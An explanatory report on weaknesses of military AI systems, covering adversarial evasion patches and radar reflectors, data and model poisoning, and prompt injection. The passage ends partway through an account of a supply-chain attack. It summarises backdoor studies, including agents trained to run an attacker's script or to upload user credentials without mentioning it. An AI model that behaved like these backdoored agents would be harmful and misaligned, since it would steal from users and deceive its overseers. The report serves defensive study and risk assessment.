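# AI vulnerabilities in military digital systems: assessing the threat and regulating the risk

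## What AI do armed forces use, and how do its weaknesses differ from ordinary software flaws?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) includes any trained computer model that an armed force uses, whether to draft a memo or to pick out a vehicle in drone video. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, which a computer tunes by working through examples. An AI system is the model together with its data, software, hardware, connected tools and users. An adversary can attack the computers that run the system, as with any software, but can also attack the model itself by corrupting what it learns or by giving it inputs that cause errors. Researchers call the study of attacks on models adversarial machine learning.

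Security specialists distinguish vulnerability, threat and risk. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, a threat is someone able and willing to exploit it, and risk combines the likelihood of exploitation with the harm it would cause. Suppose a patch of paint can fool a vehicle detector. That weakness is a vulnerability even if nobody has noticed it. An opposing army with the paint and a reason to use it is a threat. The risk depends on how the detector's output is used. The same weakness can carry a much greater risk in a detector that cues a missile than in one that sorts archive footage.

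### Systems now in use

Most public detail about military AI comes from the United States. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, opened a general assistant, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. This portal gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models, which generate text in reply to text. It offers Gemini and, since August 2026, Grok and ChatGPT.

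The number of users is large but uncertain. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quoted a senior official who said that 1.7 million of DoD's 3 million personnel had used the GenAI.mil portal, about 500,000 of them almost daily. Some 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week as Harper's article, reported a higher official figure. The two figures conflict if they count the same people, because the number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever logged in.

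GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is still restricted by law or policy. The War Department grades cloud services by "impact level", based on how sensitive their data is, and certifies every tool on the portal at Impact Level 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT keeps its data inside the portal's environment and that OpenAI does not train its models on that data. Staff have also built agents on the portal, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as searching files or running code.

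In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified data. It added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic was not included. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, traced the rift between the company and the department to a dispute over limits on military use of its Claude models. In September officials still described the expansion of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to secret and top secret networks as a future step.

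For analysis and targeting, DoD relies on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges intelligence, troop records and supply data into one picture for commanders. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. DoD's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. That is about 340 targets a day, and at that rate an error affecting one target in a thousand would occur about every three days. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the official count in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). An attacker who corrupted Maven could therefore disrupt work that once ran on several separate systems.

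Perception models turn raw sensor data into labels. A detector draws a box around a shape in an image and assigns it a class, such as "truck", with a confidence score. The feeds that Maven merges include satellite imagery and object detections from drone video, according to Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. A wrong label can therefore reach a commander's screen. These models can also run aboard a drone or sensor, where computing power is scarce, so engineers often store the weights at lower numerical precision. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a model compressed this way inherits the original's weaknesses and adds some of its own.

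### The parts of an AI system and how attackers reach them

Developers training a model to find military vehicles in aerial images, for example, start with a large set of pictures, each with a label such as "tank" or "truck". An attacker who slips pictures into the set or changes labels can change what the model learns. Large general-purpose models are more exposed at this stage because their developers gather text and images from a huge range of public websites.

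During training, a program runs the pictures through the model, measures how wrong the answers are and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of pictures, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, f the model and L a penalty for a wrong answer. An attacker can interfere through the training code, through the outside software libraries on which that code depends, or through a contractor that does the training on the customer's behalf.

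The resulting weights are stored in a file. Anyone who can write to the file can change the model's behaviour, and anyone who can read it can run a private copy and study it for as long as they like. Many organisations adapt a model from an outside supplier instead of training their own, so a flaw may already be in the weights when the military receives them.

Inputs are harder to guard in war than in an office. A firewall can keep an adversary out of a classified network, but military cameras have to observe the adversary's own vehicles, which it can paint, cover or move. AI assistants are similarly exposed through the text they read. The War Department says Gemini on GenAI.mil draws on retrieved documents and Google Search, so text written by outsiders can reach the model without a break-in.

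If an agent has tools for sending messages or running code, an attacker who steers the model may be able to use them too. Hosting covers the servers, networks and user accounts around the model, which attackers reach by familiar means such as stolen passwords.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's design and training data. Testers assume this to measure the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and might know the design but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interfaces open to ordinary users. Military secrecy tends to limit attackers to black-box attacks, but it helps much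 less when a system builds on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or when a drone comes down in enemy territory with the model aboard.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harm by the property that an attack destroys. One such property is confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can obtain information. A detector trained on secret satellite images might reveal what the satellites can see. In 2019, Jason Matheny, then director of a security think tank at Georgetown University, raised this problem and advised protecting a trained model at the highest classification of its training data (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*).

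Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or the results. Matheny's example of a failure was a classifier mistaking an image of a tank for a school bus. Mistaking a school bus for a tank could be worse.

Availability means the system works when its users need it. Some attacks, which require no inside knowledge, send a model inputs that make it use far more computing time than usual. A missile-warning system that answers correctly but a minute late has failed. Stanley has said that DoD already lacks computing capacity, which would leave little spare capacity to absorb such an attack.

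Vassilev and colleagues add another type of attack, misuse, for generative models, which produce text, images or other content. In a misuse attack, the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model, for instance to obtain instructions that those restrictions would normally block.

### Why flaws in models are different

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, so engineers can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code and patch them. A machine-learning model learns its rules from training examples, and training does not directly constrain how it responds to anything else. A tank detector may have learned to recognise tanks by their tracks, or by the muddy ground under most of the tanks in its training photographs, and its developers cannot simply read the model's weights to find out which.

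Another weakness of language models is that data can act as instructions. The operator's rules, the user's question and any retrieved document all reach the model as one stream of text, so a sentence in the document can work as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the data to the database separately from the command, but language models have no equally firm way to separate the two.

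Fixing an AI model is also less certain to work than fixing ordinary software. Developers can retrain the model, filter its inputs or set another model to monitor it, but these measures may only make bad behaviour less likely without removing its cause. Researchers have found that backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a chosen trigger, can survive both retraining for a new task and additional safety training. A buyer cannot audit a model's weights for a planted flaw as it might audit open-source code. Common machine-learning algorithms lack the proofs of security under stated conditions that some cryptographic methods have, and developers adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice.

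Testing provides limited assurance because there are so many possible inputs. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 values, or roughly 10^24,082. Ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone could test, but engineers can use the branches in the code to group inputs that the program treats alike, then test a few from each group. A neural network's inputs can't be grouped as clearly, and it can give different labels to two images that look identical to a person. New defences often appear strong in their designers' tests and then fail against an attack the designers did not foresee.

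### What stays the same

AI systems still run on ordinary computers. A US government request for information on the security of AI agents, published in the Federal Register (2026), separates risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login checks and memory management, from those that come from the model. An intruder with an administrator's password can copy the model's weights or alter its results directly, without using a manipulated image to fool the model. An unpatched server may allow the same access.

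Scale makes this worse. Michael Aaron Cody argued in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) that each expansion of GenAI.mil adds credentials, stored projects and software connections that a foreign intelligence service could probe. This is an opinion piece, and Cody cites no breach of the portal, but the growth from 80,000 to 1.7 million users makes his concern reasonable.

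Conventional safeguards do not solve the newer problems, though. The Impact Level 5 certification, which the War Department cites as making GenAI.mil's tools "secure for operational use", covers how a cloud service protects data of a given sensitivity. It does not measure how the model responds to a document containing hostile instructions.

### Errors without an attacker

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. A detector trained on desert images may miss vehicles in snow, and an assistant may cite a regulation that does not exist. Ordinary testing can estimate how often such errors occur if the test cases resemble the conditions of use. The estimate is a poor guide to performance under attack, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs on which the model fails and uses them repeatedly. A detector that is right on 99.9% of ordinary images can still fail on most of the images that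 an adversary has prepared. An investigator cannot tell from a single missed tank whether snow or deliberate camouflage was the cause.

### NIST's classes of attack

The NIST taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, leaves out accidental errors and conventional cyber attacks. It sorts attacks on models by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's aims, access and knowledge. The main classes are these:

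| Class | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a trained model misreads it | Control over what the model receives | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the examples used in training | A way to add or change some training data | Integrity, availability |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model itself, sometimes to plant a backdoor | Control of the weights or training code, for example as a supplier | Integrity, availability |
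| Direct prompting | Types text that overrides the operator's instructions | A user's access | All three, and misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that the model will read | Control of a document, web page or message | All three |
| Privacy attacks, including model extraction | Works out training data, or copies the model, from its answers | Usually only the ability to send queries | Confidentiality |
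| Energy-latency attacks | Sends inputs that use up computing time | The ability to send queries | Availability |

Attackers can combine these attacks. For example, they often use model extraction to prepare for another attack. With a working copy of a detector, an adversary can test evasion attacks in private until one succeeds, and only then use that one in the field.

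## How can altered inputs make a military recognition model fail?

An evasion attack alters only the input to a trained model. The change may be a printed pattern on a truck's roof, a metal reflector beside a tank, faint static in a radio call or a pause between two packets of network traffic. If the attack works, the model misses the object or mislabels it, while the software appears to work normally.

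### How small changes add up

Researchers describe the attack as a search for the most damaging change of a limited size:

maximise L(f(x + d; θ), y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i

Here x is the original input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and y is its correct label. The change d contains one number, dᵢ, for each pixel, and e is the most that any pixel may change. As in the training formula, f is the model, θ its weights and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Training adjusts θ to make L small, whereas the attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts d to make L large. When e is small, a person comparing the original and altered images would notice little or no difference.

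The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model labels an image "tank" when the total passes a threshold. The image has 10,000 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and a picture of a tank clears the threshold by 1.5. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. All these changes push the score down, by a total of

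10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0.

The score ends up 0.5 below the threshold, so the model no longer detects the tank, although no pixel has changed by more than about five of the 256 shades in an ordinary digital image. Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its positive and negative effects would mostly cancel. If all the weights had the same magnitude, random changes would typically shift the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. A model can therefore work well on grainy images and still fail when an attacker makes changes no larger than the grain.

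Deep neural networks are harder to analyse than linear models because a pixel has no fixed weight. Its influence depends on the other pixels and on many layers of calculation. Attackers therefore compute the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss. They treat the network as roughly linear near the original image and move every pixel by e in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Even these attacks may miss the worst possible change, which a single step would find in a linear model.

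### Attacking an unseen model

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which an enemy will rarely have. The enemy can instead train a substitute model on similar data, alter an input until it fools the substitute, and use that input on the real target. Researchers call this transfer. It works because models that learn the same task from similar examples tend to rely on similar cues.

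*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, measured how much keeping a model secret protects it from attack. The researchers trained a small network to sort everyday photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the network cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had to guess its design and train a substitute on separately collected data still cut it to 18%, when random guessing would score 10%. Blurring the substitute's training pictures, to imitate a different camera, weakened the attack by only two more percentage points. The test used a simple model and tiny images, so the exact figures will not carry over to a military detector, but they suggest that hiding a model's weights offers less protection than a security officer might expect.

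### From pixels to printed patterns

An attacker who cannot break into the network that carries the images has to change the scene in front of the camera. A printed pattern has to work despite the printer's limited colours, changing light, odd viewing angles and blur at a distance. Its designers therefore optimise it over many simulated sizes, rotations and brightness levels at once.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, ran one of the first outdoor tests of such attacks from above. With full knowledge of a car detector, they designed a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof and a set of long strips for the ground around it. They filmed from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres, and reported cuts of 25% to 85% in the detector's confidence. The ground strips were more effective in digital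 tests but less effective than the roof patch outdoors. On a white car parked in the sun, the detector kept 29% of its original confidence with the roof patch and 75% with the strips.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest this is because the strips work only if they lie in the right place relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. Their outdoor figures are those of Du and colleagues, but they also ran digital tests. In these, an optimised roof patch cut a standard accuracy score from 56% to 6%, and a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so much of the damage came from simply covering the roof. Without any patch, simulated weather and lighting changes lowered the score to 34%.

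The RAND researchers' patches reduced detection to nearly zero in digital tests on three models, but were less successful outdoors. The researchers drove a Jeep through desert and scrub while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (120 metres). The patches disrupted detection at about 100 feet but stopped working above that height. Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding something from surveillance aircraft at their operating distances could take a patch the size of a football field. They also calculated that a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still expose the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that detections are spread evenly through the video. Neighbouring frames look alike, so detections may instead come in bunches with longer gaps between them.

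In a more recent experiment, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) built the practical limits into the decal's design. They measured the colours that one printer could produce, restricted the decal to a vehicle's flat upper panel and removed detail too fine for an airborne camera. In simulation, the attack's success rate against object detectors was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than that of a control pattern of the same size. It did better against some segmentation models, which label an image pixel by pixel. Tests with printed decals detected no effect, but they could rule out only success rates above 13.3%. The simulation had given 12.1%, so the tests did not settle whether the printed decals work.

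The outdoor results of RAND and of Du and colleagues conflict less than the heights suggest, because the effect depends on how many pixels cover the pattern. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, as in one of Shrestha and colleagues' settings, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide and its finer detail is lost. A longer lens would restore that detail, but the attacker rarely knows which lens the enemy has fitted or how high the aircraft will fly.

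Short-range attacks have worked better. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella to attack drones that automatically follow a person. These drones judge distance by the size of the box their tracking model draws around the target. The umbrella makes the model draw a smaller box, so the drone responds as if the person were moving away and flies closer. Every time the researchers tested it on a drone they had built around models they knew fully, the umbrella drew the drone close enough to net, crash or disrupt. It also worked on three commercial drones whose software they had not seen. The attack was designed mainly for drones following within 20 metres.

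Clothing can also hide people from detectors. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success rates above 90% from most viewing angles for a patterned outfit, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect on the same kind of detector. Other tests used ranges or scales far from those of a battlefield. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, and the "real-world" vehicles in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) were 1:24 scale models.

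### Radar, voices and network traffic

Synthetic aperture radar builds images from the radar echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, so it works at night and through cloud. People find these images hard to read, which makes automatic recognition attractive but also means that an attacker's changes do not need to be subtle.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack with corner reflectors, three-sided metal shapes that send radar waves back towards their source. A search program chose where to put four reflectors, each 30 centimetres across, on and around a military vehicle so that they would work from any direction. The recognition model was 99.6% accurate in ordinary tests, but with the reflectors in place it mislabelled 69.1% of the images it had identified correctly. Randomly placed reflectors caused it to mislabel only 7.4%, so their positions mattered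 far more than the presence of metal. Using eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%, and knowing the radar's exact viewing angle raised it to as much as 99.2%. Reflectors optimised against one model also fooled others, though at very uneven rates.

All of this was done in a software simulation, which left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between vehicle and reflector. Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar system. A crew would also have to place each reflector precisely and adjust the arrangement after the vehicle moved.

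Crude changes to sound recordings did more damage than a sophisticated attack in the RAND team's test of a model that identified Mandarin speakers. A military might use such a model to sort intercepted calls. Imperceptible, mathematically optimised noise lowered the model's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while plain static lowered it to 56% and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. A 10% reduction in that rate did serious damage without listeners noticing. The comparison is slightly unfair, however, because the optimised noise was designed to attack speech transcription, a different task.

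Network-intrusion models look for signs of an attack in features such as packet sizes, timing and the number of connections. An intruder can pad messages, slow them down or spread them over several connections, but the traffic must still work. The simple limit e therefore poorly describes what the intruder can change, and a realistic test must search only among changes that keep the traffic working. That restriction favours the defender. But the intruder's changes don't have to pass through a printer, a lens or the weather, so a change that works in rehearsal is more likely to reach the model intact.

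### Defences

In **adversarial training**, developers attack a model with altered inputs while it is learning and teach it the correct labels for those inputs. They choose the model's parameters, θ, to minimise the largest loss that an allowed change, d, can cause, averaged over all training examples. Including an attack in every training step multiplies the computation needed, and the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

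Training on altered images protects a model best against the kinds of change used in that training. A model trained to resist faint changes across a whole image may still fail when a bright patch covers a small part of it. Retraining can still remove a known weakness. In another RAND simulation, a reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut a radar detector's accuracy score from 57% to 32%. Retraining on such images brought the score back to 56%, but an enemy could respond by moving the reflectors.

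**Randomised smoothing** provides a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and returns the label that the model gives most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability, greater than one half, that a noisy copy receives the winning label. No change can then alter the answer if its total size, √(Σdᵢ²), is smaller than

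R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The change in the tank example has a total size of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2.0, more than three times the guaranteed limit. Stronger noise would raise the limit if p stayed the same, but it would also bury the picture and make the model less sure of its answer.

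Printed patches lie even further outside the guarantee. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each pixel by 0.5 has a total size of 10. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be just as stable as a right one. The system estimates p from a sample, so the result is highly probable rather than certain. A good estimate can take thousands of runs of the model per image, which is a heavy load for a computer on a small drone.

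**Combining sensors** forces an attacker to fool several at once. A colourful patch does not affect radar, and a radar reflector may be visible to a camera. Zhang and colleagues also recommend running separate models on the same image at different scales, since a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them.

The software that merges the results can fail, though. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona, with no attacker involved. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a military system should keep tracking an object when its label changes. They also warn against a simple majority vote, because a case that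 confuses one sensor may confuse another. Defense One (2025) described a Chinese company that already markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visible-light cameras together.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), DoD's agency for high-risk research, ran a programme on such defences called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD's researchers built a testbed, Armory, to test defences against known attacks under varied conditions. They also extended an existing software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which DARPA (2021) hoped to make a standard tool. According to DefenseScoop (2024), DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024 and had passed some of its tools to DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA's later SABER programme focused on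 operational red teaming.

### Would an enemy choose something cheaper?

Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to DoD than the academic literature implies, because an enemy has easier options. A transmitter that plants false echoes in a radar image can deceive both the human analyst and the model, so an enemy who has one has little reason to craft a signal that fools only the model.

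Wartime practice lends this view some support. Satellite images from August 2023 showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels air base. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that the tyres were there to confuse weapons that compare a camera's view with stored images. The Defense Post quoted Moore as saying that many computer vision models would "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Devising this tactic did not require a substitute model or a gradient, though The War Zone noted that its effectiveness was unknown.

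The claim that crude methods are better value has not yet been properly tested. The RAND study did not examine decoys. In the radar simulation, careful placement made the same number of reflectors about nine times as effective, and the patterned clothing hid people from a detector that ordinary camouflage barely affected. Printing an optimised pattern need not cost much more than printing an ordinary one. Most of the expense is in learning enough about the target, and access to a public model or a captured drone greatly reduces it.

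Sceptics who doubt that printed patterns can fool a detector have the stronger argument for vehicles watched by high-flying surveillance aircraft, because most patterns fail when the camera is far away and its characteristics are unknown to the attacker. Their argument is much weaker for small drones that follow people or vehicles at a few tens of metres or less. Testers should try tyres, nets and inflatable decoys as well as optimised patterns, because training a model to resist one kind of deception gives little assurance that it will resist the others.

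## How can training data, models and suppliers be compromised before a system is fielded?

An attacker who reaches the training data, the weights or the supporting software before delivery can build in a weakness to exploit later, whereas an evasion attack exploits one the model already has. The most troubling result is a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes how a model that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues could learn to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

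### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker adds m poisoned examples to n clean ones. Each poisoned example combines an ordinary input with a trigger, t, and gives the attacker's preferred answer, y*, as the correct one. Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average loss over both groups,

(1/(n + m)) × [Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σ L(f(xⱼ + t; θ), y*)],

where i runs over the clean examples and j over the poisoned ones. A large network can make both sums small by answering normally unless the trigger is present. Clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger, so they give the model little reason to unlearn the exception.

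Accuracy tests miss the backdoor because their inputs rarely contain the trigger. If a buyer tests a detector on 10,000 images and only five contain the trigger, even a backdoor that works every time lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

The attack on an object detector in *CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as its trigger. The attack's success rate levelled off once poisoned images exceeded 0.9% of the training set, and the detector still worked normally on scenes without the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the same pattern for adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a language model. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% however many poisoned examples the adapter was trained on.

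### Collecting and labelling the data

Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If an address has lapsed, an attacker can buy it and serve a different picture from the one the curators saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites earlier work that found it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

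Text is open to a similar attack through the comment sections of other people's websites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used simulated comments to estimate how often a planted comment would reach a training set. Of about 182,000 pages from a public web archive, 3.4% had a comment section. When software reduced such pages to plain text, 71.9% of the comments survived, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated commenting tools can manage that volume. The study also examined online advertisements, but these were not a workable route because their text did not appear in the scraped pages.

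Even when a detector is trained on classified imagery rather than web content, people have to label the images, and a military may hire a contractor to do it. In a set of 100,000 images, the 0.9% that sufficed in the umbrella experiment would be 900 images, few enough for one dishonest labeller to alter. Contractors also often supply the examples that developers use to fine-tune a language model for a particular task. There is much less research on how feasible it is to infiltrate these firms than on how feasible it is to poison web data.

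### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the number of poisoned documents in the training data mattered far more than their share (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously measured poisoning as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a large model that share is an enormous amount of text, so the attack had seemed harder as models grew.

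Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard training set held 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, so it ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest. Some of the smaller models were trained on half or double the standard amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

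The researchers deliberately chose a harmless behaviour for the backdoor, which was meant to make the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. They measured this by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

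Smaller experiments showed the same pattern with other behaviours. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

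These results fall well short of showing that the same attack would work on a fielded military assistant. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the initial training on bulk text, survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

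In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a method. It sees getting any chosen page into the training set as the attacker's main difficulty, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

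### Follow-ups with more dangerous behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines.

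The backdoor survived, and on 92.7% of the test requests that contained the trigger, the largest model issued the command to download and run the attacker's script at least once in 32 attempts. A chance of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, so it does not show that the backdoor works reliably on any single attempt. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks matched those of clean models.

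Such poisoned documents would be hard to filter out because the most effective ones stated the rule as if it were a fact, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. Fake conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger achieved only 3.2% in the same test.

However, this attack used far more poisoned documents than the 2025 study, since a share of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting any success in 32 attempts. This was a single training run. Ten times the 250 documents used in the 2025 study therefore produced a dangerous backdoor that rarely worked, although that may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

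Researchers disagree about the effect of model size. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make models favour one company over its competitor, and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the bias in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. The difference in what the two teams planted may matter, because a preference between companies can show up in any answer, where ordinary fine-tuning may correct it, while a triggered command stays inactive during fine-tuning. Neither team tested anything close to a frontier model.

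The success of a poisoning attack also depends on which poisoned examples are used. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), different sets of poisoned examples, equal in number and drawn from the same pool, gave success rates between 3% and 80%. A security officer should not treat 250, or any other count, as a threshold below which a dataset is safe.

### Weights and model files from other people

A buyer who downloads finished weights has to trust everyone who has trained them. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) simulated a dishonest publisher by fine-tuning open-weight models on thousands of software-engineering conversations, each in a clean and a poisoned version. The poisoned version had a system date in 2026 and one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker.

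Once the date reached 2026, the resulting agents did what the user asked but also issued the upload command on at least 99.6% of requests. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The original model, shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies, so the fine-tuning had taught the agents not to mention it. Scores on 18 standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. A buyer who ran acceptance tests with the date set to 2025 could easily have missed it too. Five of the six poisoned versions did issue the upload command without the trigger, but on no more than 0.6% of requests. To find it, the buyer would have had to check the agents' commands, not just their replies, over a large number of requests.

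Pallakonda and colleagues also repeated the training 161 times with different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. The agents never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but commonly did with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean examples did not prevent this. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often sent credentials even without the trigger, which would make them easier to detect.

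A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Some formats for saving, or "serializing", a model, including Python's widely used "pickle", let the file contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that merely loading a tampered model can run an attacker's code. The attacker does not need a trigger, and the model may otherwise work perfectly.

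Malicious code embedded in a model file has a better remedy than a backdoor in the weights. Formats such as safetensors store the weights as plain numbers with a short description, so loading them runs no embedded program. Malware scanners can check files in older formats. Neither measure reveals a backdoor, because the backdoor is only numbers among the weights.

### An attack on open-source AI software

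LiteLLM is an open-source tool that connects programs to AI models, and it often holds the passwords and access keys for both. On 21 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of it on the Python Package Index, the public site where most Python programmers get the software they install.

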